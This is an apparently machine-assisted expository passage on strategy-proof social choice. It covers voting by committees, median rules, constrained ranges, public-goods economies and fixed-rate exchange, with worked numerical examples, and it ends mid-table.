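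The two-outcome theorem applies only if voters can also compare any two intervals and every single-dipped ranking of the intervals is possible. Both conditions hold if everyone compares two intervals by their best plots first and, if these are the same, by their next best. A strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity can then select only the two extreme intervals. If the rule also treats voters alike, it selects the upper interval when at least a fixed number q of voters like the top plot best, and the lower interval otherwise.

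Which interval a voter prefers can depend on whether she compares best plots or worst plots first. A voter with the ranking 1432, whose best and worst plots are both in {1, 2}, prefers {1, 2} if she compares best plots first and {3, 4} if she compares worst plots first. Suppose we do not know which method voters use, and count a lie as profitable only if it helps the voter under every responsive preference over the intervals. We can then say that this voter prefers both {1, 2} and {3, 4} to {2, 3}, but not which of the two she prefers.

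Basu Mallik and colleagues give one profile at which {2, 3} can survive under this standard. We can extend the idea to a whole rule for two voters. We call a voter "low" if she prefers {1, 2} to {2, 3} and {2, 3} to {3, 4}, "high" if she ranks these three intervals in the opposite order, and "torn" if {2, 3} is her worst interval.

- If one voter is low and the other high, the rule selects {2, 3}.
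- If one is torn and the other is not, it selects the other voter's favourite.
- If both are low or both are high, it selects their shared favourite.
- If both are torn, it selects {3, 4} if both like plot 4 best, and {1, 2} otherwise.

A low voter facing a high one can reach only {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and she gets the better of the two by reporting her preferences honestly. A torn voter always gets one of the extremes, so no lie is certain to help her.

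This rule relies on a very cautious view of what voters can compare. A voter with the ranking 1423 counts as torn between {1, 2} and {3, 4}, although she prefers plot 1 to plot 4 and plot 2 to plot 3, because the two intervals can be compared only through {2, 3}. If we accept that she prefers {1, 2}, and that a voter with the ranking 4132 prefers {3, 4}, then voters can have any of the four single-dipped rankings of the three intervals. A strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity can then no longer select {2, 3}. This holds even if some voters are still torn. If the rule selected {2, 3} when a torn voter reported honestly, it would have to select {2, 3} whatever she reported, because she would prefer either of the other intervals.

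Basu Mallik and colleagues also let the outcome be any non-empty set of points, such as a shortlist of sites, but require every selected point to be some voter's favourite. A single-dipped voter's favourite is always an end of the line, so the outcome can only be the lower end, the upper end, or both. Everyone ranks "both" second, so each voter again has one of only two possible rankings, one the reverse of the other, as on the road between two towns.

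If the rule treats voters alike, it has two thresholds, q₁ and q₂. It selects only the lower end if fewer than q₁ voters favour the upper end, only the upper end if at least q₂ do, and both in between. With three voters and thresholds of 1 and 3, it selects a single end if everyone agrees and both ends otherwise. If the thresholds are equal, it never selects both. If the rule doesn't treat voters alike, each end has its own winning coalitions, such that at least one end always wins.

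The requirement about favourites rules out more outcomes here than efficiency would. For example, there could be four plots and two voters, who rank them 1234 and 4321. Plot 2 is efficient, because every other plot is worse for one of the voters, but it is neither voter's favourite.

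## What shapes can the range take when an outcome has several parts?

The flatmates in the earlier examples faced two decisions, about a dog and a piano, so they had four possible outcomes. With k objects to accept or reject, there are 2ᵏ outcomes, which form the corners of a k-dimensional cube. If a strategy-proof rule can reach every corner, and what a voter thinks of one object does not depend on the others, the rule must decide each object separately. If some corners are missing from the range, separate decisions can produce a missing outcome, so the rule has to coordinate them.

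### One vote for each object

A preference over sets of objects is *separable* if adding an object the voter likes on its own always improves a set and adding one she dislikes makes it worse. In 1991, Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou showed that when voters may report any separable preference, the strategy-proof rules that can select every set are exactly those that use *voting by committees*. Each object has its own winning coalitions, and the rule selects the object if the voters whose favourite set contains it form one of its winning coalitions. With three voters, there are 18 families of winning coalitions for each object, so there are 18³ = 5,832 such rules for three objects.

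Nobody can manipulate these rules, because a vote for an object can only help that object and does not affect the others.

Option sets explain why no other rule works. Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, first prove that the outcome depends only on the voters' favourite sets. With the other voters' reports fixed, suppose a voter's favourite set is X, the outcome is Y, and Z is any other set in her option set. If X and Z both include some object, or both exclude it, then Y must do the same. If it didn't, a voter with the same favourite set who cared more about this object than about all the others together would also get Y, but she would prefer Z and could obtain it by lying.

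If some sets in her option set include an object and others exclude it, at least one of them matches X on that object, so the outcome does too. The voter therefore gets her way on every object she can affect, however she votes on the others. Because this is true of every voter, only votes about the dog determine whether the flatmates get a dog. Each object is then a choice between two outcomes, which winning coalitions decide.

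So a voter's option set is a smaller cube within the full one. With three objects, it can be a corner, an edge, a face or the whole cube, but never three corners of a face. Nehring and Puppe call such sets *gated*. A set is gated if, for every outcome x, the set contains an outcome that lies between x and every member of the set. On a line, the gated sets are the intervals. If voters may report any ranking, no outcome counts as lying between two others, so the only gated sets are single outcomes and the whole range, as in step 2 of the option-set proof.

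Each part of an outcome, or *component*, can also have more than two possible values. Le Breton and Sen's *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (1999) shows that strategy-proof rules still decide each component separately if voters have strict, separable preferences and the domain is rich enough. If voters may rank a component's values in any order, and at least three values are reachable, then that component has a dictator by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Different components can have different dictators, so the rule as a whole need not have one. Le Breton and Weymark's *Strategy-proof social choice with continuous separable preferences* (1999) shows that when preferences are continuous and separable, strategy-proof rules on a product of sets are tops-only.

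### Medians in several dimensions

Suppose a town must set the daily opening hours of its pool and its library. An outcome is a pair of numbers, and each voter has an ideal pair. In 1983, Kim Border and James Jordan proved a result for separable preferences that improve along any straight line towards the ideal point. A strategy-proof rule that can select every point must apply a generalised median to each component. The fixed points and winning coalitions may differ between components.

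For example, if three voters' ideal points are (1, 6), (4, 2) and (8, 5), taking the median of each component gives (4, 5), which is nobody's ideal. The second voter's option set is a box, with 1 to 8 hours for the pool and 5 to 6 for the library. Her best point in this box is (4, 5), because she can get her ideal of 4 hours for the pool but can't bring the library below 5.

These rules also work if the range is a box and some voters' ideal points lie outside it. Such a voter finds her best point in the box by moving each component to the nearest available value, so she can vote for that point instead.

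### When some combinations are impossible

Now suppose the town has staff for only eight hours in total. The range is then a triangle, and a rule that decides the components separately can select a point outside it. In an example from *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998), rescaled here to eight hours, three voters propose (5, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 5), with the pool's hours listed first and the library's second. The pool opens for the largest number of hours that at least two proposals meet or exceed, which is 4. The library opens for the largest number of hours that any voter proposes, which is 5. Each proposal fits within eight hours, but the outcome needs nine.

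If library hours also need the support of two voters, the outcome is (4, 2). Under this rule, the outcome is within the limit whenever all three proposals are. Two of the three voters proposed at least as many pool hours as the outcome gives, and two proposed at least as many library hours, so at least one voter did both. Her proposal was within the limit, and the outcome has no more hours of either kind, so it is within the limit too.

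With m services, n voters and a quota of Q for each service, the same argument requires a voter who belongs to all m coalitions. Each coalition may leave out up to n − Q voters, so such a voter is certain to exist only if m(n − Q) < n. With three services and three voters, Q must be 3, so each service opens for the fewest hours anyone proposed.

Barbera, Masso and Neme (1997), in *Voting under constraints*, gave a general condition for finite sets of outcomes, the *intersection property*. For sets of objects, let Y be any infeasible set. For each object k, pick a coalition Cₖ that can enforce Y's decision on k. If Y contains k, this is a winning coalition for k. If it does not, Cₖ is a coalition whose members can keep k out by all voting against it. The property requires that, for every infeasible Y and every such choice of coalitions,

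⋂ (over feasible Z) ⋃ (over objects k on which Y and Z differ) Cₖ ≠ ∅.

In words, there must be a voter who fails to do her part in at least one of her coalitions, whichever feasible set she votes for.

The property holds exactly when feasible votes always produce a feasible outcome. Suppose first that feasible votes produce an infeasible Y. For each object k, let Cₖ contain everyone whose vote agrees with Y on k. Then each voter's feasible vote agrees with Y on every object whose coalition includes her, so the property fails. Conversely, if the property fails for Y and some choice of coalitions, every voter can vote for a feasible set that agrees with Y on every object whose coalition includes her, and together these votes produce Y. For components with more than two values, the condition uses two coalitions per component, one that can keep the value from falling below Y's and one that can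 keep it from rising above Y's.

Nehring and Puppe found a simpler test that uses only minimal impossible combinations. These are lists of decisions that cannot all hold together, but could if we dropped any one of them. If we pick one winning coalition for each decision on such a list, at least one person must belong to all of those coalitions.

### At most one, or exactly one

The following cases assume that each voter's ideal set is feasible.

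If an outcome can include at most one of x and y, the only infeasible set is {x, y}. It differs from {x} on y, from {y} on x, and from the empty set on both, so the intersection in the formula is Cᵧ ∩ Cₓ ∩ (Cₓ ∪ Cᵧ), which equals Cₓ ∩ Cᵧ. Every winning coalition for x must therefore share a member with every winning coalition for y. With three voters, majority voting meets this condition because any two majorities overlap, but a quota of one does not, because one voter can bring about x while another brings about y.

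This rule is equivalent to a median rule. A voter whose ideal is {x} likes x and dislikes y, so she ranks the empty set second and {y} last. If her ideal is {y}, she has the opposite ranking. These preferences are single-peaked on a line with {x} at one end, {y} at the other and the empty set in the middle.

**Exactly one of x and y.** The empty set is now infeasible too. If the members of some coalition vote for x and everyone else votes for y, exactly one of the two groups must win. The winning coalitions for x therefore determine those for y, and any family of winning coalitions for x is allowed. These are the two-outcome rules from earlier.

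In *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005) state only the half of this condition that stops both sides from winning. That half is not enough. In their illustration with two voters, each of two alternatives needs both votes to win. If the voters disagree, neither alternative wins, although one of them must.

**Exactly one of x, y and z.** Majority voting no longer works, because three voters may each vote for a different object, and then none is selected. Only dictatorships are possible with this range. Suppose a coalition D votes for x and everyone else votes for y. Exactly one of the two groups wins, so D wins for x exactly when the others would not win for y. The same is true with z in place of x, so D wins for z exactly when it wins for x. All three objects therefore have the same winning coalitions, and whenever we divide the voters into two groups, exactly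 one group wins.

Let D and E be winning coalitions. Suppose the voters in both vote for x, those in D but not E vote for y, and everyone outside D votes for z. Object z cannot win, because all its supporters are outside D, and y cannot win, because all its supporters are outside E. So x wins, which means that the voters in both D and E also form a winning coalition. Repeating this step shows that the voters who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition. There can be only one such voter, who is the dictator. If there were two, we could put one of them in a group alone and everyone else in another group, and neither group would win.

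With only two objects, the step with D and E is impossible, because the voters there support three different objects.

Suppose the rule treats voters alike and uses the same quota for each of three objects. Nehring and Puppe's test then gives simple limits on the quota:

| How many of the three objects are allowed | Condition on the quota q with n voters | Possible quotas with nine voters |
|---|---|---|
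| At most one | q > n/2 | 5 to 9 |
| At most two | q > 2n/3 | 7 to 9 |
| At least one | q < n/3 + 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Exactly one | q > n/2 and q < n/3 + 1 | None |

With an odd number of voters, majority voting on each object always produces an outcome in the range exactly when every minimal impossible combination contains only two decisions. Nehring and Puppe show that this is equivalent to requiring that, for any three outcomes in the range, a single outcome in the range lies between every pair of them. The condition holds if at most one object may be chosen, since the empty set lies between any two of {x}, {y} and {z}. It fails if exactly one must be chosen, since the empty set is then outside the range and no other outcome lies between every pair.

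### Ranges of other shapes

Barberà, Massó and Serizawa extend the theory to continuous components and ranges of almost any shape. They assume that the range is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded, and has full dimension. In the plane, full dimension rules out isolated points and bare lines. An outcome must become better for a voter when any of its components moves towards her ideal point and none moves away. The strategy-proof rules with such a range are then those that choose each component by a generalised median and satisfy the intersection property.

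The proof starts with small boxes inside the range. If every voter's ideal point lies in the same box, the outcome does too. Border and Jordan's theorem then shows that the rule is a generalised median on that box. Any point in the interior of the range has a box around it, because the range has full dimension. The rest of the proof shows that the medians for different boxes fit together into one rule, and that this rule also applies at the edges of the range.

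Many of these rules have no dictator. With eight staff hours, for example, the town could use any generalised medians to choose up to 3 hours for the pool and up to 5 for the library, and require unanimity to exceed either limit. The paper also constructs rules for some very irregular shapes in the plane. In these rules, one voter dictates within a box, but the outcome can leave the box only if every voter wants it to. The paper does not recommend such rules, but uses them to show that an irregular range does not by itself force a full dictator.

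The result depends on which preferences voters may have, as well as on shape. In an example from Nehring and Puppe, a budget is divided in whole units among three public goods, with the third getting whatever the first two leave. The possible amounts for the first two goods again form a triangle. But a voter whose ideal is (4, 4) may prefer (5, 3) to (4, 3), because (4, 3) spends an extra unit on the third good. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa's assumptions exclude this preference, since (4, 3) is closer to her ideal on the first good and equally close on the second. If voters may report any additive preferences over the three goods in which each further unit of a good is worth less than the last, the only gated sets are single outcomes and the whole triangle. Every strategy-proof rule that can reach every outcome in the triangle then has a dictator.

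### Voters whose ideal is infeasible

Barberà, Massó and Serizawa also assume that every voter's ideal point is feasible, which they call a limitation. In the town with eight staff hours, this assumption excludes voters who would most like six hours at the pool and six at the library. Such preferences are common, and allowing them can make a rule manipulable.

Suppose three voters can have at most one of two objects, x and y, and an object needs a majority of votes to win. Voter 1 would like both, and ranks {x} above {y} and {y} above nothing. Voter 2 votes for y and voter 3 votes for neither. If voter 1 votes for x, her best feasible option, each object gets one vote and neither wins. If she votes for y instead, y wins, which she prefers. Requiring all three votes does not help, because she has the same reason to lie when voters 2 and 3 both vote for y.

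Voters with feasible ideals could have only four of the six rankings of {x}, {y} and the empty set. The new preferences, held by voters who want both objects, add the two rankings that put the empty set last. All six rankings are then possible, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof rule that can reach all three outcomes must have a dictator.

*Voting by Committees under Constraints* allows any set of feasible outcomes and lets a voter's ideal outcome be infeasible. Its main theorem concerns *additive* preferences, under which a voter gives each object a positive or negative value and compares sets by their totals. Every additive preference is separable, but with three or more objects some separable preferences are not additive. For example, a voter with separable preferences may prefer {x} to {y} but prefer {y, z} to {x, z}.

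The theorem divides the objects into the smallest possible blocks such that any feasible choice within one block can be combined with any feasible choice in the others. This division is unique. If a block has two possible choices, winning coalitions decide between them, as in two-outcome voting. If it has three or more, one voter dictates the choice, and different blocks can have different dictators.

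Suppose our two flatmates will certainly get broadband, may get a dog, and may get a washing machine, either alone or with a dryer. A dryer without a washing machine is impossible. The six feasible outcomes come from three blocks:

| Block | Possible choices | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband | Broadband | Nobody |
| Laundry | Nothing, washing machine, or both machines | One flatmate |
| Dog | No dog, or a dog | Any two-outcome rule |

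For instance, the first flatmate could choose the machines, while the flatmates get a dog only if both vote for it. With additive preferences, this rule is strategy-proof even if the first flatmate would most like a dryer without a washing machine.

The rule is no longer strategy-proof if flatmates may have any separable preference. Suppose the first flatmate likes dryers and dislikes washing machines, but a dryer is much more useful to her if there is a wet dog. She would rather have both machines than neither if there is a dog, but would rather have neither if there isn't. Her ideal is a dog and a dryer, so her best feasible outcome includes the dog and both machines. If she votes for that outcome and the second flatmate votes against the dog, they get both machines and no dog, so she would do better to vote for no machines.

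The theorem for separable preferences is more restrictive. If a strategy-proof rule can reach at least three outcomes and has no dictator, its range must be a full cube, apart from objects that it always or never selects. One instance is Aswal and colleagues' result that forbidding a single set of candidates for a club forces a dictator. But when every set is feasible, additive and separable preferences allow exactly the same strategy-proof rules.

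### Convex ranges in the plane

*Strategy-proofness on Euclidean spaces* (Storcken, Peters and colleagues, 1997) studies a different restriction, separable quadratic preferences, under which a voter's loss is a weighted sum of each component's squared distance from its ideal value. Voters report only their ideal points. The range of a strategy-proof rule must then be closed. It must also be *Cartesian*, meaning that any reachable value of one component can occur with any reachable values of the others.

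Suppose a single voter chooses from a disc, which is not a Cartesian range, and her ideal point lies outside it, up and to the right. Her best point in the disc depends on which component matters more to her, but the rule's only input is her ideal point, so it cannot determine which point is best. In a Cartesian range, the best value of each component is the available value nearest her ideal, whatever the weights.

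A Cartesian range can still have gaps. Suppose one voter is a dictator, and the first component can be only 0 or 10 while the second can be any value between them. If her ideal value for the first component is 5, she is indifferent between 0 and 10. The rule can break the tie using her ideal value for the second component, choosing 0 if that value is below 5 and 10 otherwise. She has no reason to lie, but the rule no longer decides the components separately, and a tiny change in her report can move the first component from 0 to 10. Storcken and colleagues show that neither of these can happen if the rule must also respect unanimity or be efficient.

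If voters care only about how close the outcome is to their ideal point, both components carry equal weight and the range need not be a Cartesian product. For example, a dictator can choose from a disc, because the nearest point in it depends only on the dictator's ideal. There is also no reason to prefer one pair of axes to another. With ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 8) and (10, 2), taking the median of each coordinate gives (4, 2). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, take the medians and turn back, we get (6, 6). Both rules are strategy-proof.

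For these preferences in the plane, a strategy-proof rule that depends only on ideal points is continuous exactly when its range is convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents. For example, suppose a kiosk can go anywhere on the shore of a round lake. When all voters report the same ideal point, the rule must select the nearest point on the shore, by fact 2. If that ideal point moves across the centre of the lake, the kiosk jumps to the opposite shore. Theodore Motzkin proved that a closed set in the plane is convex if every point of the plane has only one nearest point in the set. So if a closed range is not convex, the outcome jumps somewhere as the shared ideal point moves.

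## What do range arguments show about economies with divisible goods?

The option-set proof needs a voter who ranks y first and x second. When outcomes are amounts of divisible goods, such as hours of opening time or money for a park, economists usually assume that preferences are *continuous*, which means that no outcome can come second. If a voter's favourite is 6 hours, for example, she also likes every amount close enough to 6 better than 2. Infinitely many outcomes therefore come between her favourite and any other outcome. Bossert and Weymark (2006) explain in *Social Choice* that the original proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem fail for this reason when the set of outcomes has no gaps. The option-set proof can be repaired, but only with more information about the range.

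### Two peaks instead of first and second place

Barberà and Peleg replace "y first and x second" with a continuous preference that has a high peak at y and a lower one at x. Suppose voter 1's favourite number of hours is 2. After one of her reports, voter 2 can reach 6 hours. After another report with the same favourite, he cannot reach 6 or anything within half an hour of it. Let voter 2's utility from z hours be the larger of

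2 − 3|z − 6| and 1 − |z − 2|.

His utility is 2 at 6 hours, 1 at 2 hours, and less than 1 at every other outcome more than half an hour from 6. He therefore gets 6 hours after voter 1's first report and 2 hours after her second. If her first report is true, she gains by submitting the second, as in step 1 of the finite proof.

The high peak has to fit into the gap around 6. If voter 2 could reach 5.9, 5.99, 5.999 and so on, but not 6 itself, there would be no gap, and any continuous preference with its top at 6 would rank some of these outcomes above 2. The proof therefore requires option sets to be *closed*, meaning they contain every outcome they come arbitrarily close to.

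Weymark derives the closedness of the range from fact 1, that every admissible preference has a best outcome on the range. Suppose x is not in the range, but the range contains outcomes as close to x as we like. Take a continuous preference with x as its only favourite. The argument assumes that voters may report such a preference for any x. Any reachable outcome y is worse than x, so by continuity some reachable outcome near x is also better than y. The preference therefore has no best outcome on the range, which contradicts fact 1. Option sets are closed too, because each is the range of a reduced rule.

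Step 2 of the finite proof now uses two preferences with their high peak at the missing outcome v and their lower peaks at w and x respectively. Step 3 doesn't require a particular second choice, since voter 1 only has to like y best and prefer x to z. So if the range has at least three outcomes, there is a dictator whenever every voter has a single favourite in the range.

One more argument is needed when voters can have several favourites. Suppose voter 1 dictates in the case just described, where every voter has a single favourite, but at some other profile she gets y although she prefers a reachable outcome x. Let the other voters switch, one at a time, to preferences with y as their only favourite. The outcome stays y, because otherwise the voter who had just switched would gain by returning to her old report. If voter 1 now reports a preference with x as her only favourite, every voter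 has a single favourite, so she gets x. She gains by lying, so a strategy-proof rule must always give her one of her favourites.

### Why the range has an upper limit

Suppose three voters decide how much to spend on a park, and the rule selects the highest of their peaks. If every peak has to be finite, the rule is strategy-proof and can select any amount. But suppose a voter may also report that more is always better. When she does, the rule still has to select a finite amount, say 50, and she would do better to report a peak of 60. The rule can then be strategy-proof only if it has a cap, for example if it selects the highest peak or 50, whichever is lower.

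Serizawa and Weymark (2025), in *Boundedness of the range of a strategy-proof social choice function*, prove that this holds in general. With one good, the result follows from fact 1, as on the landfill road without ends. A voter who always wants more must have a best amount in the range, whatever other preferences voters may report.

With several goods, the same argument works for each good in turn if a voter may care about that good alone. It is harder if every good must matter to every voter, because someone who always wants more pool hours might still accept a finite number in return for more library hours. Serizawa and Weymark's proof uses a voter who prefers any outcome with at least slightly more pool hours, whatever happens to the other goods. Their assumptions rule out such a voter, because under them even an infinite amount of a good has finite utility. When the pool already has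 a very large number of hours, slightly more adds almost no utility, while changes in the other goods still matter to the voter.

The theorem is nevertheless correct, because we can choose a preference to suit the range. Suppose the range has no upper limit on pool hours, and fix how the voter values the other goods. Let M(t) be the most that the other goods can be worth to her in a reachable outcome with at least t pool hours. As t rises, M(t) never increases, and it approaches some level V. The other goods in an outcome with t pool hours can therefore exceed V in value by at most M(t) − V, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Now let her enjoyment of pool hours level off so slowly that what she could still gain beyond t hours is always greater than M(t) − V. Then for every reachable outcome there is another reachable outcome, with more pool hours, that she prefers. She therefore has no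 best outcome, which contradicts fact 1.

This result means that if voters may want unlimited amounts, strategy-proofness implies that the range is closed and bounded. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa's theorem in the previous section then no longer has to assume these two properties, only that the range has full dimension.

But allowing such voters makes ordinary efficiency impossible. If everyone always wants more, any finite outcome is worse for all of them than some larger one. We can require only that no other outcome in the range is better for everyone.

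### More than one dimension

Economists commonly assume that preferences are *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than both of them. If a voter is happy with 2 hours and with 6, she must also be happy with 4. Barberà and Peleg's proof uses preferences with two peaks, which violate this assumption, so it does not apply to voters with convex preferences. Their conclusion also fails on a line, since single-peaked preferences are convex and median rules are strategy-proof.

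Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proves that this escape exists only in one dimension. If voters may report any continuous convex preference and the range has dimension two or more, a strategy-proof rule has a dictator. The dimension of a range is the dimension of the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional space that contains it. An interval has dimension one, and the three corners of a triangle have dimension two. The shore of the round lake in the previous section also has dimension two, even though it is a curve.

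An example with three outcomes shows why dimension matters. Suppose a town can open its pool and library for (0, 0), (4, 0) or (0, 4) hours, with the pool's hours first. Let a voter's utility be αp + βq for p pool hours and q library hours, where α and β may be negative. Her utilities from the three outcomes are 0, 4α and 4β. These can be in any order, depending on α and β, so all six rankings are possible and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. If the outcomes are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0) instead, the middle one is the average of the other two and can never come last, so her ranking must be one of the four single-peaked ones.

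Moreno and Moscoso (2001) explain in *A Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies* that when the range has at least two dimensions, any two outcomes in it have a third off the line through them, so voters can rank the three in any order. Zhou's proof follows Barberà and Peleg's but uses this third outcome where they used a preference with two peaks.

Zhou's theorem may seem to conflict with the strategy-proof rules that take a separate median for each component. Those rules need separable preferences, and a convex preference need not be separable. In the earlier example with ideal points (1, 6), (4, 2) and (8, 5), the medians gave (4, 5). Suppose the second voter, whose ideal is (4, 2), mainly wants the two services to open for about six hours in total, because she pays for the staff. Her loss at (p, q) is

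4(p + q − 6)² + (p − 4)² + (q − 2)².

At (4, 5) her loss is 45. If she claims that her ideal is (1, 2), the medians become (1, 5) and her loss falls to 18. She cannot lower the library's hours below 5, so she cuts the pool's hours.

### When more is always better

The theorems so far assume that voters can have too much of a public good. That is reasonable for the opening hours of a pool that voters pay for, but less so when a fixed budget pays for schools, roads and police. People may then want as much as possible of each, and disagree only about how to divide the money. Moreno (1999) proves a version of the theorem for this case in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for pure public goods economies when preferences are monotonic*.

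In Moreno's result, only the *undominated range* counts. It consists of the reachable outcomes for which no other reachable outcome has at least as much of every good and more of some good. With a single good, it contains at most one outcome, since everyone prefers the largest amount. Suppose voters may report any continuous *increasing* preference, under which more of every good is better and more of one good is never worse. If the undominated range contains at least three outcomes, then under any strategy-proof rule some voter is a dictator on the profiles where everyone's preference is *strictly* increasing, meaning that more of any single good is always better.

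The limitation to these profiles is necessary. Suppose three public goods share a budget of 1. Voter 1 chooses which good gets all the money, unless voter 2 reports that his utility is the product of the three amounts, in which case the town provides nothing. A voter 2 who really has this utility gets zero from every outcome, so he has no reason to lie. If he has any other preference, the only change he can make by lying is to replace voter 1's choice with nothing, which cannot help him. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, but voter 1 does not always get her choice.

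Moreno shows that rules like this always have at least one wasteful outcome in their range. If every outcome in the range uses the resources fully, so that no feasible outcome has more of one good and no less of the others, the dictator decides at every profile. There is also a full dictator if voters may report only strictly increasing preferences and the closure of the range (the range plus any outcomes it comes arbitrarily close to) has at least three undominated members.

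If preferences must be convex as well as increasing, some rules without a dictator return, even in two dimensions. Suppose the town can choose (10, 0), (0, 10) or a compromise:

| Compromise | Can a voter rank it last? | Strategy-proof rule without a dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | No | Yes |
| (5, 5) | No | Yes |
| (3, 3) | Yes | No, if preferences are strictly increasing |

The mixture (5, 5) is at least as good as the worse of (10, 0) and (0, 10), and (7, 7) has more of both goods than (5, 5). So a voter can never rank (7, 7) last among the three outcomes. Preferences over them are therefore single-peaked with (7, 7) in the middle, even though the outcomes form a triangle. If the compromise is (3, 3) instead of (7, 7), voters can rank the three outcomes in any order.

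*Strategy-Proof Mechanisms with Monotonic Preferences* (Moreno, 1994) gives a rule for three outcomes arranged like those in the first row. Voter 1 gets her favourite, unless it is (0, 10) and is not also a favourite of voter 2. In that case she gets (7, 7), her second choice. Voter 2 could regret blocking (0, 10) only if he liked (10, 0) best and (7, 7) least, and no increasing convex preference has that order. The later paper has a larger example, in which the town can choose any point on or inside a quarter-circle. Its rule takes the median of the voters' favourite amounts of the first good and then provides as much as possible of the second.

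Moreno and Moscoso construct a rule that escapes but is not a median. If we add (2, 8) to the outcomes (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), their rule gives voter 1 her favourite unless it is (10, 0), in which case voter 2 chooses between (10, 0) and (7, 7). Anyone who likes (10, 0) best must rank (7, 7) second, so voter 1 has no reason to lie. Yet voters can rank (7, 7), (2, 8) and (0, 10) in any order, so these preferences are not single-peaked on any line.

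Moreno and Moscoso strengthen Zhou's condition to exclude all such rules. For any two outcomes in the undominated range, there must be a third such that none of the three has at least as much of every good as some mixture of the other two. A strategy-proof rule whose undominated range meets this condition has a dictator whenever all preferences are strictly increasing.

The condition matters for ordinary budgets. If a town divides a fixed sum between two public goods with constant prices, the outcomes that spend the whole sum lie on a line, and the town can use a median rule. With three goods, they form a triangle, which satisfies the condition. Zhou had already proved that a strategy-proof rule for such budgets with three or more goods has a dictator if it selects the voters' favourite whenever they all report the same preference.

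### Public goods together with private ones

Most decisions about public goods also affect what people have left for themselves. Moreno and Moscoso (2011) extend both main theorems to this case in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods*. They assume that each person cares only about the public goods and her own private goods, and that having more private goods never makes her worse off.

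- If people may have any continuous preference of this kind, a strategy-proof rule has a dictator whenever its range contains at least three different bundles of public goods.
- If preferences must also be convex, there is a dictator whenever the bundles of public goods in the range have dimension two or more.

A dictator here gets the best combination of public goods and her own private goods that the rule can ever give her. Other people's reports may still affect how the rule divides the remaining private goods.

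An example shows why the second result does not cover a single public good. Suppose three neighbours share the cost of a park equally. Each has a favourite size at that price, and with convex preferences she likes a size less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The neighbours can therefore choose the median of their favourite sizes. Moreno and Moscoso cite a 1999 article by Serizawa for the result that, with one public and one private good, equal cost sharing is the only possibility if the rule must be strategy-proof, treat people alike and balance its budget.

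The proofs use preferences in which the value of private goods depends on the public goods. For example, someone may need money for a car only if there is no bus. If the rule's designer can exclude such preferences, payments make other rules possible (see the next section).

### Private goods and market prices

These theorems do not apply when all goods are private. Each person would like all the goods for herself, so there is no shared favourite outcome, and facts 2 and 4 are of little use.

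Some strategy-proof rules then have no dictator and are even efficient. In an example from Moreno and Moscoso, three people have three units of one good, which they can convert one for one into another. Each person chooses her favourite bundle within a budget. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be 0 or 1, depending on whether each person's reported utility from having nothing is positive. The budgets are

1 + m₂ − m₃, 1 + m₃ − m₁ and 1 + m₁ − m₂.

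They always add up to three, and nobody can affect her own, but each person can take a unit from one of the others and give it to the third. Such a rule is *bossy*, and most economists consider it unsatisfactory.

A more natural way to allocate private goods is trade at prices that balance supply and demand, but this is not strategy-proof. Suppose two traders have divisible goods. Trader 1 has 10 loaves and 2 bottles of wine, and trader 2 has 2 loaves and 10 bottles. Each trader's utility is the number of loaves times the number of bottles, so each starts with a utility of 20. At a price of one bottle per loaf, trader 1 wants to sell four loaves and trader 2 wants to buy four. Both end up with 6 loaves and 6 bottles, and a utility of 36.

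With this utility, trader 1 would spend half her wealth on bread at any price. If she claims she would spend 70%, the price that balances supply and demand rises to 1.6 bottles per loaf. She then ends up with 7.875 loaves and 5.4 bottles, and her true utility rises to about 42.5. Given trader 2's report, trader 1 can reach a curve of bundles, one for each price, and her honest report does not get her the best bundle on it.

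### Trade at fixed rates

We can make trade strategy-proof by fixing the price in advance. Suppose a loaf always costs two bottles. Each trader reports a preference, the rule calculates how much each would like to trade at this rate, and they trade the smaller amount. Trader 1's option set is a straight segment from her original bundle to the one she would have after selling as much as trader 2 wants to buy. If her preferences are convex, she likes bundles on this segment less the further they are from her favourite, and an honest report gets her that favourite. The same holds for trader 2. The rule is a generalised median because the amount traded is the median of the two desired amounts and zero.

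Strategy-proofness reduces trade. At two bottles per loaf, trader 1 wants to sell 4.5 loaves, but trader 2 wants to buy only 1.5.

| | Trader 1's loaves and bottles | Her utility | Trader 2's loaves and bottles | His utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 10 and 2 | 20 | 2 and 10 | 20 |
| After trade at the fixed rate | 8.5 and 5 | 42.5 | 3.5 and 7 | 24.5 |
| After one more loaf for one more bottle | 7.5 and 6 | 45 | 4.5 and 6 | 27 |

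Both traders would be better off in the last row, but the rule does not allow the extra exchange.

Adding a second round at one bottle per loaf would not solve the problem. If trader 2 is honest, he buys 1.5 loaves in the first round and 1.75 in the second, and his utility is about 27.6. If he instead reported a preference for buying nothing at the first price and four loaves at the second, he would end up with 6 loaves, 6 bottles and a utility of 36.

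A fixed rate of one bottle per loaf would have been efficient for these two traders, but the designer has to choose the rate before knowing their preferences. For most other preferences, that rate also leaves some useful trades undone.

In *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Barberà and Jackson (1995) study strategy-proof rules for two traders and two goods. They assume only that nobody ever ends up with a bundle she likes less than her original one, a condition called *individual rationality*, and show that such a rule can have at most two rates of exchange, one for each direction of trade. For example, trader 1 might be able to sell bread for one bottle a loaf or buy it for two. With convex preferences, she will want to do at most one of these. Her report settles the direction, and the traders then exchange the smaller of the two amounts they want.

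The possible trades in each direction must lie on a straight line, because a curve that bends in one trader's favour bends against the other. Suppose trader 1 can sell nothing, sell two loaves for six bottles, or sell four loaves for eight bottles.

| Trade | Trader 1's bundle | Trader 2's bundle |
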